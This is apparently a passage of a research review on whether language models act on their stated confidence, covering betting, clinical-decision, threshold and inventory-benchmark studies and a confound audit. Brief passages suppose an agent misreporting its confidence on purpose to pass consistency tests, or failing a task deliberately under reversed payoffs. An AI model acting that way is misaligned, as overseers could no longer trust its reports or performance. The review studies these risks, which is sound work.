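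Suppose a "Yes" share costs m dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. If a model forecasts a probability of b, the expected gain under that forecast is b − m dollars per Yes share, so the model should bet on Yes when b is above m and on No when b is below m. With a forecast of 70% and a price of 45 cents, it should bet on Yes.

The researchers first checked whether the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, with heads priced at 25 or 75 cents. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of four cases. Because the odds were known, this test serves as a control, and it shows that most of the models could compare a probability with a price.

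On the forecasting questions, no model's bets matched its own forecasts more than 79% of the time. The GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. Random choices can't explain this, because each model mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the instructions about how much risk to take.

Pal and colleagues also compared the size of each bet with the best size given the forecast, and when the prompt called for caution about risk, most models did worse than if they had never bet. The side a model bets on is a safer measure than the size, because sizing a bet takes more arithmetic and one of the two worked examples in the coin prompt is wrong. The example gives a bet of $13.30 on No when Yes has a probability of 15% and a price of 25 cents, but the formula named in the prompt gives $40.

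### Whether the market price explains the bets

The models saw the price only when they bet. Because a price is evidence about what other people think, a sensible forecaster might change its mind on seeing it. The bet would then follow the new belief, so comparing it with the old forecast would be unfair.

This objection explains less than it seems to. Suppose a model gives the price a weight w and its own forecast a weight 1 − w. Its new belief is (1 − w)b + wm, and the difference between this and the price is

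(1 − w)b + wm − m = (1 − w)(b − m).

For any w below 1, this has the same sign as b − m. Averaging moves the belief toward the price but never past it, so the model should still bet on the same side. With a forecast of 70%, a price of 45 cents and equal weights, the new belief is 57.5%. A model that follows the prompt's formula for cautious betting would still bet on Yes, but it would bet $23 instead of $45. A model that maximized its average winnings would still bet the whole $100.

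A model that fully adopted the price as its own estimate would have no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, its choice of side would carry no information about its forecast. The prompt also told the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the price, and a new estimate can differ from the earlier forecast even if the price has no influence. If the forecast was 50% and the price is 45 cents, a second estimate ten points lower reverses the bet. Both effects would push the share of matching bets toward 50%, so they can't explain why the GPT models fell below 50%.

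A model might make a more systematic mistake by betting on the outcome it considers more likely instead of the one that the market underprices. If it forecasts 30% for an event priced at 20 cents, it should buy Yes, but this model would bet on No because the event probably won't happen. If its forecasts were usually less extreme than the market's, it would bet on the wrong side most of the time. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

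The prompt may also have influenced which side the models bet on. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one worked example, in which the trader's estimate is ten points above the price and the right bet is on Yes. A model that copied the example would lean toward Yes regardless of its own forecast. The models' bets often disagreed with their forecasts, but they may have misunderstood the task rather than ignored their beliefs.

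### Searching for answers and standing by them

Two further tests by Pal and colleagues avoid the problem with prices. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliable and told models to search only when they were unsure. Pal and colleagues scored, from −1 to +1, whether a model searched less often on questions where it had stated higher confidence elsewhere. This didn't require them to assume a particular threshold for being "unsure".

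Most scores were positive but well short of +1, and some were close to zero. A low score is hard to interpret when a model rarely searches or gives nearly every answer the same confidence, because there is little variation to compare.

The other test measured whether a model changed its answer after a user told it the answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT models did badly at betting but best here, so a single test isn't enough to establish whether a model generally acts on its confidence.

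The score also depends on how confidence is measured. Llama scored 0.04 when the researchers used the probability it gave to calling its own answer true, but 0.59 when they sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed with the original. Both calculations used the same behavior under challenge. Pal and colleagues accept that part of the gap between belief and action may come from poor measures of belief.

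They also found that calibration correlated only weakly with consistency across models, at 0.17 on average, while task performance correlated with consistency at 0.51. These averages are rough because each test included at most seven models, but they fit the distinction between estimating one's chances accurately and acting on that estimate.

### Testing a report without knowing the payoffs

Pal and colleagues had to assume that a model wanted to win its bet in order to say which side it should take. Yamin and colleagues avoid such assumptions because we don't know what a language model values, if anything. They look for inconsistencies that would appear whatever the agent's preferences are. They allow some randomness in the agent's choices, but require its preferences to depend only on the outcome and not on other details of the case.

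A model's decisions can reveal information that its stated confidence left out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the 30% reflected all the information the model used, about 12 of those 40 should have the disease, the same rate as among the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, the model used information that the 30% didn't convey.

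The report can be inaccurate and still pass. If 45 of the 100 patients were ill, the test would require only that the disease be equally common in both groups. Preferences can't explain a failure. An agent with a strong preference for avoiding missed illnesses would diagnose more patients at 30%, but that preference would not help it pick out the ones who are ill.

Yamin and colleagues also check whether choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With two actions, a model fails if, for example, it diagnoses 10% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of illness, 60% of those it gives a 50% chance, and 30% of those it gives an 80% chance. No stable preference would make its diagnosis rate first rise and then fall as illness becomes more likely.

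A doctor who can also defer may do so mostly at intermediate levels of confidence that the patient is ill, so deferrals should rise and then fall as confidence increases. The researchers therefore weight each action by how much more useful it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. In the following example, the weights are 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out the disease.

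| Stated chance of disease | Diagnoses it | Defers | Rules it out | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |

The weighted average rises throughout, so this model passes. A real model's weights are unknown, so the test checks whether any set of weights makes the average rise. A model fails only if none does.

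An agent that passes both tests behaves as a nearly rational agent could if it believed its reports, but passing doesn't prove that it believes them. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still pass. The decoupled agent in the running example could also pass if its reports always stayed 40 points below the belief it acts on, because the two would rise and fall together. To detect that gap, researchers need known payoffs that fix where the threshold should be.

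### Results in four clinical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last with both minimal and high reasoning. For each of 200 cases per setting, they asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, and repeated this five times.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test, meaning the action contained information about the illness that the report lacked. To measure how much, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the illness from the report alone, then added the action and recorded how far the prediction error fell.

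| Model | Average fall in prediction error | Settings where choices clearly shifted steadily |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. For DeepSeek, adding the action reduced the error by 22.4% for heart disease but by no more than 1.5% in any other setting. The improvement was statistically clear in only 8 of the 16 combinations. On the second test, 9 combinations showed a clear steady shift, 6 were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

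The "decisions" in this experiment were close to being reports themselves. The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, and defined "Yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition. The answer had no consequences. If a model's verbal judgment rises with its numerical one, then two of its descriptions agree, which is easier to achieve than acting on a probability when mistakes have consequences.

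The failures on the first test are also less damning than they look. When the researchers repeated the same request for a probability, the answers typically varied by about ten points. If a model produces a new estimate for each conversation, as Wolff and Folli suggest people do, its action reflects a second estimate. Two imprecise estimates are more informative than one, so the action could help predict the illness even if the stated probability accurately reported the first estimate.

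When told that its estimates would be scored by squared error, Llama changed its answers by about 22 points, more than twice as much as they varied on repetition, so random variation doesn't fully explain the shift. That scoring rule rewards honest reports, so an agent that was already reporting its belief had no reason to change its answer. The other models' answers changed about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated.

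Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model thinks that half of a group of patients have high blood pressure, and puts the chance of heart disease at 40% for those who do and 20% for those who don't. It should then put the chance at 30% for a patient from that group whose blood pressure it doesn't know. The models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those whose decisions best fit their reports didn't necessarily follow it more closely. An agent's choices can therefore follow its probabilities fairly well even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

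### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a single report is imprecise, researchers can combine several. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models on three kinds of case, using 500 of each. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

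For every case, a model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, using different formats. In the other 13, it made decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. From the answers, the researchers inferred one hidden belief per case and how each type of answer depended on it. They learned these relationships from some cases and tested them on others by inferring the belief from one group of answers and predicting the rest.

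For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so the models' answers give little sign of separate beliefs for reports and decisions.

For the best models, a single stated probability carried over 90% of this predictive power. That share counts only improvement over guessing, which orders half of all pairs correctly. For example, if the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87%, the share would be (0.87 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5), or about 93%.

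The combined belief also does better on Yamin and colleagues' first test. Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for it, the decisions of highly capable models added very little information about the true outcome, with average violations below 5% on their scale. This supports the idea that single reports fail partly because they are imprecise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass.

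### The same payoffs in three forms

Predicting a decision well doesn't mean that the decision was right. A model could have a threshold of 40% where the payoffs call for 10%, and the researchers would simply learn to expect this. To compare the thresholds models used with the ones they should have used, Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways:

- as a threshold, where the model should screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10%;
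- as a cost of errors, where missing a case is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient;
- as a bet, which gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

A bet that gains r points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1 / (r + 1), which is 10% when r is 9. The cost version has the same threshold, since screening is better when p × r is greater than 1 − p. The researchers used four values of r, which gave thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

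They then estimated each model's threshold, the belief at which it was equally likely to choose either action. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the correct thresholds and used nearly the same ones in all three versions. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B were further off and changed with the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described another way.

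Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion might explain the reluctance to bet. But if only the points matter, changing the wording shouldn't change the threshold. A researcher who saw only the bets would either overestimate these models' caution or underestimate their confidence.

The threshold version may also be easier, regardless of the model's beliefs, because it gives the model the rule that the other versions require it to derive. All of the prompts told the models to reason before answering, so in the threshold version a model could write down a probability and compare it with the stated 10%. The strongest model's success with bets and costs is therefore more impressive than its success with thresholds.

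### Why the studies disagree

Barkan and colleagues found that a fitted threshold on stated confidence reproduced nearly all decisions in their contract experiment. Pal and colleagues found models betting against their own forecasts. Both results can be true because the tests differ in several ways.

| Test | What the belief is about | Report and choice | Required threshold | Payoffs | Agreement |
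|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | The agent's own success | On the same line | Fitted to the choices | Fixed | Nearly complete |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Events in the world | Separate conversations | Set by the market price | Vary by question | At most 79% |
| Pal and colleagues, search tool | The agent's own answer | Separate conversations | None | None stated | Weak to moderate |
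| Yamin and colleagues | Patients' illnesses | Separate conversations | None | None stated | Good for stronger models |
| Smolin and Wilder | Illness, hidden roles, study results | Separate conversations | Fitted, then compared with the correct one | Varied | Good for the strongest models |

In the contract experiment, the stated probability and the choice appeared on the same line, so either could have influenced the other. Asking for them in separate conversations prevents this, but estimates also vary from one conversation to the next. To measure this variation, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. The stated probabilities also predicted decisions better when both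 followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

Pal and colleagues found some evidence that writing down a number also matters. When they had three open models add their confidence to their answers, the models became more consistent about which answers they defended against a user. The consistency score rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence from repeated answers, but by only 0.01 when they used the probability the model gave that its answer was true. An experiment that collects the report and the choice in one conversation will therefore tend to overstate the agreement an agent would show if nobody asked for its confidence, while one that uses separate conversations will tend to understate the agreement between a choice and the estimate behind it.

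The choice of threshold can change the verdict on the same decisions. Suppose an agent states 50%, 70% and 90% equally often and acts whenever it states more than 60%. A threshold fitted to its decisions will explain all of them. But if the payoffs require 80% confidence to act, the third of decisions made at 70% are wrong. Both results are correct, because the first shows that the agent's decisions follow its reports and the second shows whether it acts on those reports as the payoffs require.

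This is harder to notice when payoffs are fixed, as in the contracts. The agent in this example would look consistent until researchers raised the penalty and it still acted at 60%, much as the models in RiskEval did. Pal and colleagues' test was harder than the contracts because the market prices set a new threshold for every question.

Stronger models generally do better. Smolin and Wilder's nine models became more predictable as their general capability increased, and GPT-5.6 Terra is considerably newer than any model Pal and colleagues tested. But capability can't account for all of the disagreement, since recent models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to the penalty in RiskEval.

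The subject of the belief may explain more of that contrast. In Smolin and Wilder's prompts, the model judges a patient or a player, and both options are complete answers. Training gives it no obvious reason to prefer "screen" to "do not screen". In RiskEval, the belief concerns the model's own answer, and one option is to withhold that answer. A model that learned in training to answer whenever it can may apply a threshold properly to a patient's illness but ignore it when deciding whether to give its own answer. We therefore can't infer from the strongest models' good results how they would behave in the running example, where the agent has to decide whether to attempt a task.

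None of these studies compared the two kinds of belief directly, but researchers could do so using the same cases for both. A model that diagnoses kidney disease and puts the chance of it at 60% should also give its diagnosis a 60% chance of being right. In one conversation, researchers would offer the model a bet that wins 1 point if the patient has the disease and loses 4 if not. In another, the model would decide whether to submit its diagnosis for the same points. Each is worth accepting only if the chance of winning is above 80%, so the model should decline both. If it declined the bet but submitted the diagnosis, and still put the chance at 60% in each conversation, neither the payoffs nor the stated probability could explain the difference. The model would be treating a decision about its own work differently from a decision about the patient.

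## Whether the error remains when understanding and arithmetic are checked

In a confound audit, researchers look for the cause of a bad decision by repeating the decision with one possible cause removed at a time. If the error disappears, the removed cause may have been responsible. If it remains, something else was enough to produce it. Most controls change more than one thing, so researchers have to compare results from several controls.

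### An agent that accepts too many contracts

Suppose an agent receives 100 offers of coding contracts, each in a fresh conversation. As in the running example, success earns 1 point, failure loses 4 and declining earns 0, so the threshold for accepting is an 80% chance of success. The agent accepts 90 contracts and succeeds on 50, for a total of 50 − 40 × 4 = −110 points. The researchers know the agent's true chance of success on each contract because they have run it on every one many times.

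| Contracts | True chance of success | Average payoff of accepting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +0.5 | Accepts |
| 30 | 60% | −1.0 | Accepts |
| 40 | 35% | −2.25 | Accepts |
| 10 | 10% | −3.5 | Declines |

An agent that knew its chances and applied the rule would accept only the 20 easiest contracts and earn 10 points.

### What each control rules out

Before looking for a cause, researchers should check that the agent really accepted 90 contracts. A program usually extracts the decisions from the replies, and it can misread them, as happened in the poker study. It can also fail to read them at all. In one experiment in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, 75% of Qwen3.7-plus's replies were unreadable and were counted as decisions not to commit, so the model looked more restrained than the evidence justified. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing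 Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, warn that calls to a model can fail when too many run at once, which also produces false decisions. Reading a sample of replies by hand catches most of these errors but doesn't explain the real decisions.

**Restating the payoffs.** The researchers ask the agent how much it earns for success, failure and declining, and correct any mistake before it decides. This rules out a misread number. It doesn't show that the agent uses the number when weighing a contract, because the question directs it to a figure it can copy from the prompt and the decision doesn't. Some of Bernheim and colleagues' subjects chose the smaller payment after writing down both payments correctly. Rewarding correct answers may not produce understanding either. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject*, an account of a project in experimental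 economics, cites a study by Koppel and colleagues (2025) of more than 1,500 people in five standard games. Between a fifth and 70% of them misunderstood the game, even when correct quiz answers earned money.

Changing the penalty is a better test of whether the agent uses it. A penalty of 19 raises the threshold to 95%, so an agent with accurate estimates should decline everything. Multiplying all the original payoffs by ten leaves the threshold at 80%, so acceptances should stay the same unless the agent is risk-averse or reacts to the size of the numbers.

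Researchers can also reverse the payoffs, awarding 1 point for a failed program and deducting 4 for a working one. They should do this only after the agent has finished its work, because otherwise it could win by failing on purpose. If p is the probability that the program works, accepting is worth (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. The agent should therefore take the 10 contracts it turned down before and refuse the rest. An agent that doesn't react to any of these changes may be ignoring the payoffs, but an agent that is 99.9% sure of success would also accept at a penalty of 19.

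Researchers can offer no reward for success while keeping the penalty for failure, much as Wu and colleagues did, so that declining is the better option whatever the agent believes about its chances. This largely rules out overconfidence as the reason for accepting, but an agent that still accepts might be ignoring the payoffs or might value the attempt itself.

The agent can be offered a gamble with known odds instead of a contract with a 60% chance of success. It would draw one of 100 tickets, 60 of which win, for the same payoffs. Declining this gamble shows that the agent can weigh the payoffs, but not that it does so for its own work. The odds should match those of the contracts, so a fair coin like Pal and colleagues' wouldn't be suitable.

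The agent sees the original contract and is told its true success rate on it, which was 60% in earlier attempts. If it now declines, its own estimate was probably too high. If it still accepts, it may not have believed the figure. Moon's experiments showed that some models give their own impression about as much weight as such a figure.

An agent's results can improve for reasons other than the information it was given. Gao and colleagues gave language models playing Werewolf a running estimate of each player's secret role. Across 200 pairs of games, the villagers' side won 39.0% of the time with the estimates and 20.5% without. But the players scored only about 0.21 on a direct measure of agreement between estimates and actions. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves, who already know their teammates, helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. Gao and colleagues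 therefore don't attribute the improvement to the content of the estimates.

The researchers calculate the expected value of accepting from the agent's stated probability and the true payoffs, then tell the agent the result. If the agent states 60%, they tell it that accepting is worth −1.0 points. This removes the arithmetic but also corrects a misread penalty, so it isolates the arithmetic only for an agent that has already shown it knows the payoffs. An agent that accepts despite a negative expected value is either overriding the result or pursuing something other than points.

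The same offer should appear in several wordings, with the options in different orders. If the results stay the same, a quirk of one phrase didn't cause the error, but a misleading assumption shared by every version still could have.

### Which pattern points to which fault

Each of the seven agents below starts by accepting the same 90 contracts.

- The overconfident agent states 97%, 92%, 85% and 60% for the four groups of contracts, from easiest to hardest.
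- The decoupled agent states the true chances but acts on the overconfident agent's numbers.
- The misinformed agent knows its chances but reads the penalty as 0.4, which lowers its threshold to 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%.
- The miscalculating agent knows that the penalty is 4 but uses 0.4 in its sums.
- The skipping agent accepts any contract with a chance above 20% without weighing the payoffs, although it does the sum for a plain gamble.
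- The overriding agent does every sum correctly, then accepts anything with a chance above 20%.
- The attempt-seeking agent values each attempt at 3 points.

The table gives the number of acceptances out of 100 when the researchers apply one control at a time.

| Agent | Payoffs corrected | Gamble with the same odds | True rate supplied | Expected value supplied | Success earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
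| Overconfident | 90 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Decoupled | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Misinformed | 20 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Miscalculating | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Skipping | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Overriding | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Attempt-seeking | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Four of the seven agents decline the bad gambles, so passing the known-odds control doesn't identify the fault. Supplying the true rate stops only the overconfident and decoupled agents from accepting bad contracts. The expected value distinguishes these two because it is calculated from the probability each one states. For a contract with a true chance of 35%, the overconfident agent states 85% and sees an expected value of +0.25, while the decoupled agent states 35% and sees −2.25. The attempt-seeking agent declines the gambles because drawing a ticket involves no attempt, but it would still accept a bad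 contract even when it knows the odds.

Real results will be less tidy, because agents choose partly at random and can have several faults at once. With 100 contracts, a drop from 90 acceptances to 85 could easily be chance.

### Why the order of corrections matters

Now suppose the agent is overconfident and also misinformed. It states 95%, 85%, 70% and 30% for the four groups, and it thinks that a failure costs 1 point, so its threshold is 50%. It too accepts 90 contracts. The researchers can correct either fault or both:

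| | Agent thinks failure costs 1 | Penalty corrected to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses its own estimates | 90 accepted, −110 points | 50 accepted, −20 points |
| True rates supplied | 50 accepted, −20 points | 20 accepted, +10 points |

The agent accepts 70 contracts that it should decline. If the researchers correct the penalty first, these acceptances fall by 40, and then by another 30 when they supply the true rates. They would attribute 57% of the error to misunderstanding and 43% to overconfidence. If they supplied the true rates first, they would attribute 43% to misunderstanding and 57% to overconfidence.

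The share of the error credited to each correction depends on which is applied first, and neither order is the right one. Either correction alone stops the agent from accepting the 40 contracts with a 35% chance, so the first one applied gets the credit for them. The 30 contracts with a 60% chance require both corrections and are credited to the second. The shares also depend on the unit, because the first correction fixes 40 of these 70 contracts, or 57%, but recovers 90 of the 120 lost points, or 75%. Averaging over the two orders gives each fault half of the error, but this is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and publishing all four results avoids the need to divide it.

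The same caution applies to the split of Gemini 3 Flash's losses in RiskEval, which came from applying the decision rule first. Correcting the confidence estimates first could have produced different shares.

### When a control gives the answer away

A control can change a decision by hinting at what the researchers want. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject* describes a chatbot built to answer questions from participants in Oprea's experiment with boxes. The chatbot has to explain the rules without influencing the choice, so the researchers checked whether its replies gave advice, made false statements or did part of the subject's valuation.

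The chatbot is allowed to explain that the computer opens all 100 boxes and pays the average, and to illustrate this with three made-up boxes. It must not tell subjects to add up their boxes and divide by 100, because the experiment measures how people handle that calculation. The term "expected value" also counts as advice if the instructions don't use it, because it suggests a way of thinking about the choice.

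So far, only language models playing difficult subjects have tested the chatbot, in 15-turn conversations. With the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 2.6% of replies contained advice or suggestive wording, compared with 0.3% for the largest. Over 15 turns, this meant that about a third of the smallest model's conversations contained at least one such reply. Requests for a worked example caused the most failures.

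By this standard, several of the audit's controls give the agent too much help. Telling an agent that a contract is worth −1.0 points practically tells it to decline, and asking it to calculate its break-even chance teaches it the decision rule. In the project's planned comparison, some people get no chatbot, some get one that only clarifies the rules, and some get one that may also help with the valuation. An audit of an AI agent could use the same three conditions. If clarification alone brings acceptances down to 20, the agent had probably misunderstood the payoffs. If acceptances fall to 20 only when the agent gets help with the valuation, it more likely had trouble with the calculation.

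A correct explanation can also make things worse, as when Danz and colleagues explained a payment rule and their subjects' reports became less truthful.

### How asking for a belief changes the choice

Asking an agent for its confidence can change its decision. Croson (2000) reported that people contributed less to a common pool when the experimenter also asked them what they expected others to contribute. Wilcox and Feltovich (2000), in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and found no such effect. No difference between the two experiments fully explained the conflicting results. When Gaechter and Renner (2010) paid people for accurate predictions, contributions tended to rise.

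Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, compared ways of asking players about their beliefs. Pairs of students played the same game 36 times. One student chose Up or Down, and the other chose Left or Right. The first earned $3.80 for Up and Left, 20 cents for Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The second could never earn more than 20 cents. Some pairs answered no questions about beliefs. Others made an unpaid guess about their partner's next move before each round, and a third set stated a probability and earned money for accuracy.

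The paid question changed how people with the $3.80 prize played, while the unpaid guess had no clear effect. Rutström and Wilcox inferred these players' initial beliefs from their choices. Players who answered no questions began as if their partner had an 89% chance of choosing Left, compared with 45% for those who answered the paid question. Their partners actually chose Left in 40% and 35% of first rounds, respectively. The 89% is a very imprecise estimate, but the paid question seems to have led people to think about their partners earlier. In the published version, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) report that the effect appeared only in early rounds and only for players with strongly lopsided payoffs.

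Their explanation is that a large prize attracts people automatically and that stating a belief makes them deliberate. This could explain why games without such a prize, including those of Nyarko and Schotter and of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, showed no clear effect. The explanation is still a conjecture based on a few games. In *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, Hua (2025) registered an experiment to measure the question's effect directly by varying what researchers ask and when they ask it.

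Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from the history of play predicted choices better than the probabilities people stated. People may have to estimate their own beliefs when asked, and their estimates can be wrong.

For an AI agent, the audit should include a version of the decision with no confidence question. Suppose the agent accepts 90 contracts in that version but only 60 when it has to state its confidence first. The question prevented 30 acceptances, so a good match between confidence and choice in the second version is weak evidence about the first. Asking afterwards can't affect the decision, but the agent may give a number that justifies the choice it already made. Since estimates also vary between separate conversations, agreement across all the versions is much stronger evidence than agreement in one.

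### A reference policy that sees what the agent sees

Deb and Krishnan built one control into the scoring of STOCKTAKE, their test in which an agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. A unit costs about $4 to ship by sea and $15 by air, and every missed sale costs $20. Six hidden conditions, such as demand and port congestion, change from week to week. The agent's orders don't affect them, so every agent faces the same sequence of problems.

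The researchers compare the agent's costs with those of two other policies. One is a fixed rule that ignores all symptoms and each week orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to about 93 units. The other is a reference policy that works in three steps:

1. It reads the same weekly figures as the agent and updates the probability of each hidden condition.
2. It simulates about 200 possible futures based on those probabilities.
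3. It chooses the action with the lowest average simulated cost from a short list.

The skill score is

(cost of fixed rule − cost of agent) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference policy),

so matching the fixed rule scores 0 and matching the reference policy scores 1. In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a skill of 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. Each model managed 50 such runs in the tests, which finished in July 2026.

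| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The reference policy never sees the hidden conditions either, so Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main problem is failing to act well on correct beliefs.

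However, an agent can identify a problem correctly and still misjudge how long it will last. The reference policy uses the probability that each problem will continue, including the usual 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, while the models had only a general description. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order in the hope that conditions would ease, but the port stayed blocked through week 24. In week 22, with nothing in stock, the model ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way. It may have failed to act on what it knew, or it may have expected the port to clear sooner, but it gets credit for detecting the problem either way. The detection score also ignores false alarms, so an agent that reported all six problems every week would get full marks.

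Deb and Krishnan did catch another confound, the severity of the problem. Claude ran short of stock in 34% of the weeks in which it correctly named a problem and in 19% of those in which it missed one. This is because more severe problems are easier to notice and also cause more shortages, so the researchers chose not to rank models by how often they run short after a correct diagnosis.

STOCKTAKE doesn't rule out that the models misunderstood the incentives. The prompt lists the costs, but the researchers neither asked the models to restate them nor varied them to see whether orders changed. When Claude declined to order in week 22, it cited the extra holding costs and port charges. Holding a unit costs $1 a week and missing a sale costs $20, so Claude may have given small costs too much weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure, adding 80 units to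 the 117 already on their way when weekly demand was about 20. It could have overestimated the cost of a missed sale, or it could have expected a long closure.

Further controls could separate these explanations. Giving the models the reference policy's probabilities, including how long each problem is likely to last, would remove the difference in knowledge between them and the policy. Also showing them the simulated cost of each shortlisted action would remove the need to calculate it. A model that still chose higher-cost actions would be overriding the figures or pursuing another goal.

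### Answering questions that nobody can answer

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, published in August 2026, asked 12 frontier models 40 questions, such as whether a price would be higher ten trading days later. Price movements over that period are close to a coin flip. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline, and the study treats declining as correct.

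The models answered 6.5% of the bare questions, 14.8% when they saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. When they did answer, the average distance of their stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. These panels contained real data, but a separate experiment on 24 cases also tested invented panels, filled with figures from another date. There, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a few real figures, 37.6% with a full real panel, and 36.8% with a fully invented one. The models differed widely. Three Claude models account for most of the increase, while four models never answered and three nearly always did.

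The models could read the panels. They answered almost every question that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and got 99.9% of those answers right. An instruction to judge first whether the question could be answered at all lowered the share of answers with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. A placebo instruction of the same length, to be thorough and diligent, lowered it only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone can't explain the effect.

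The prompt set no payoffs, so the study can't rule out that the models misunderstood what the task rewards. The prompt let the models give the client their "best directional probabilistic call", and a model that answers 53% has honestly told the client that the outcome is nearly a coin flip. If only answers at least 15 percentage points from 50% count as commitments, the share with a full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%.

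A model might also take a panel of indicators as a sign that the client wants a forecast, which would explain why invented figures worked as well as real ones. If so, the instruction to judge whether the question was answerable may have worked by revealing what the researcher cared about. This reading also fits the pilot runs, where either a reminder that 50 means a coin flip or an option labeled "unknowable" suppressed the effect.

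The claim that beliefs hardly moved is also weaker than it looks. The models gave a probability only when they chose to answer, so the averages with and without a panel come from different sets of replies, and we can't see what a model believed about a case it declined. In another of the study's experiments, at least one kind of stated confidence did move with the decision. Seven models rated how much predictive edge they had, and as the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, the share of answers rose from 0% to 50% and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 14.1.

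Adding payoffs would make the test much clearer. Suppose an answer is scored by the rule described earlier, which gives an average of 0.75 points for an honest 50%, while declining earns 0.8. Answering is worthwhile only if the model puts the chance above about 72% or below about 28%. If a model restated these payoffs correctly, put the chance at 53% and still answered, it would be making a mistake under those rules, and neither its stated confidence nor a misread payoff could explain the mistake.

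## What an agent's self-report can be used for

Suppose an agent states a 50% chance of success, attempts the task and fails. A manager choosing tasks for the agent needs to know how often it succeeds when it says 50%. A supervisor wants to predict whether it will attempt the next task, and an investigator wants to know why it attempted this one. The same report can be good evidence for one and useless to another, so researchers have to validate it separately for each purpose.

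### Predicting success, predicting choices and explaining them

Researchers who use an agent's self-reports to predict its success should compare the reports with results on similar tasks, including tasks the agent would decline. The reports need good calibration and discrimination, but they don't have to influence the agent's decisions.

Researchers should compare an agent's reports with its later choices if they want to predict its next action. A report can be wrong about the task and still help predict the agent's choices. If the decoupled agent always states 40 points less than the belief it acts on, an observer who has learned this can add 40 points to its report and predict what it will choose.

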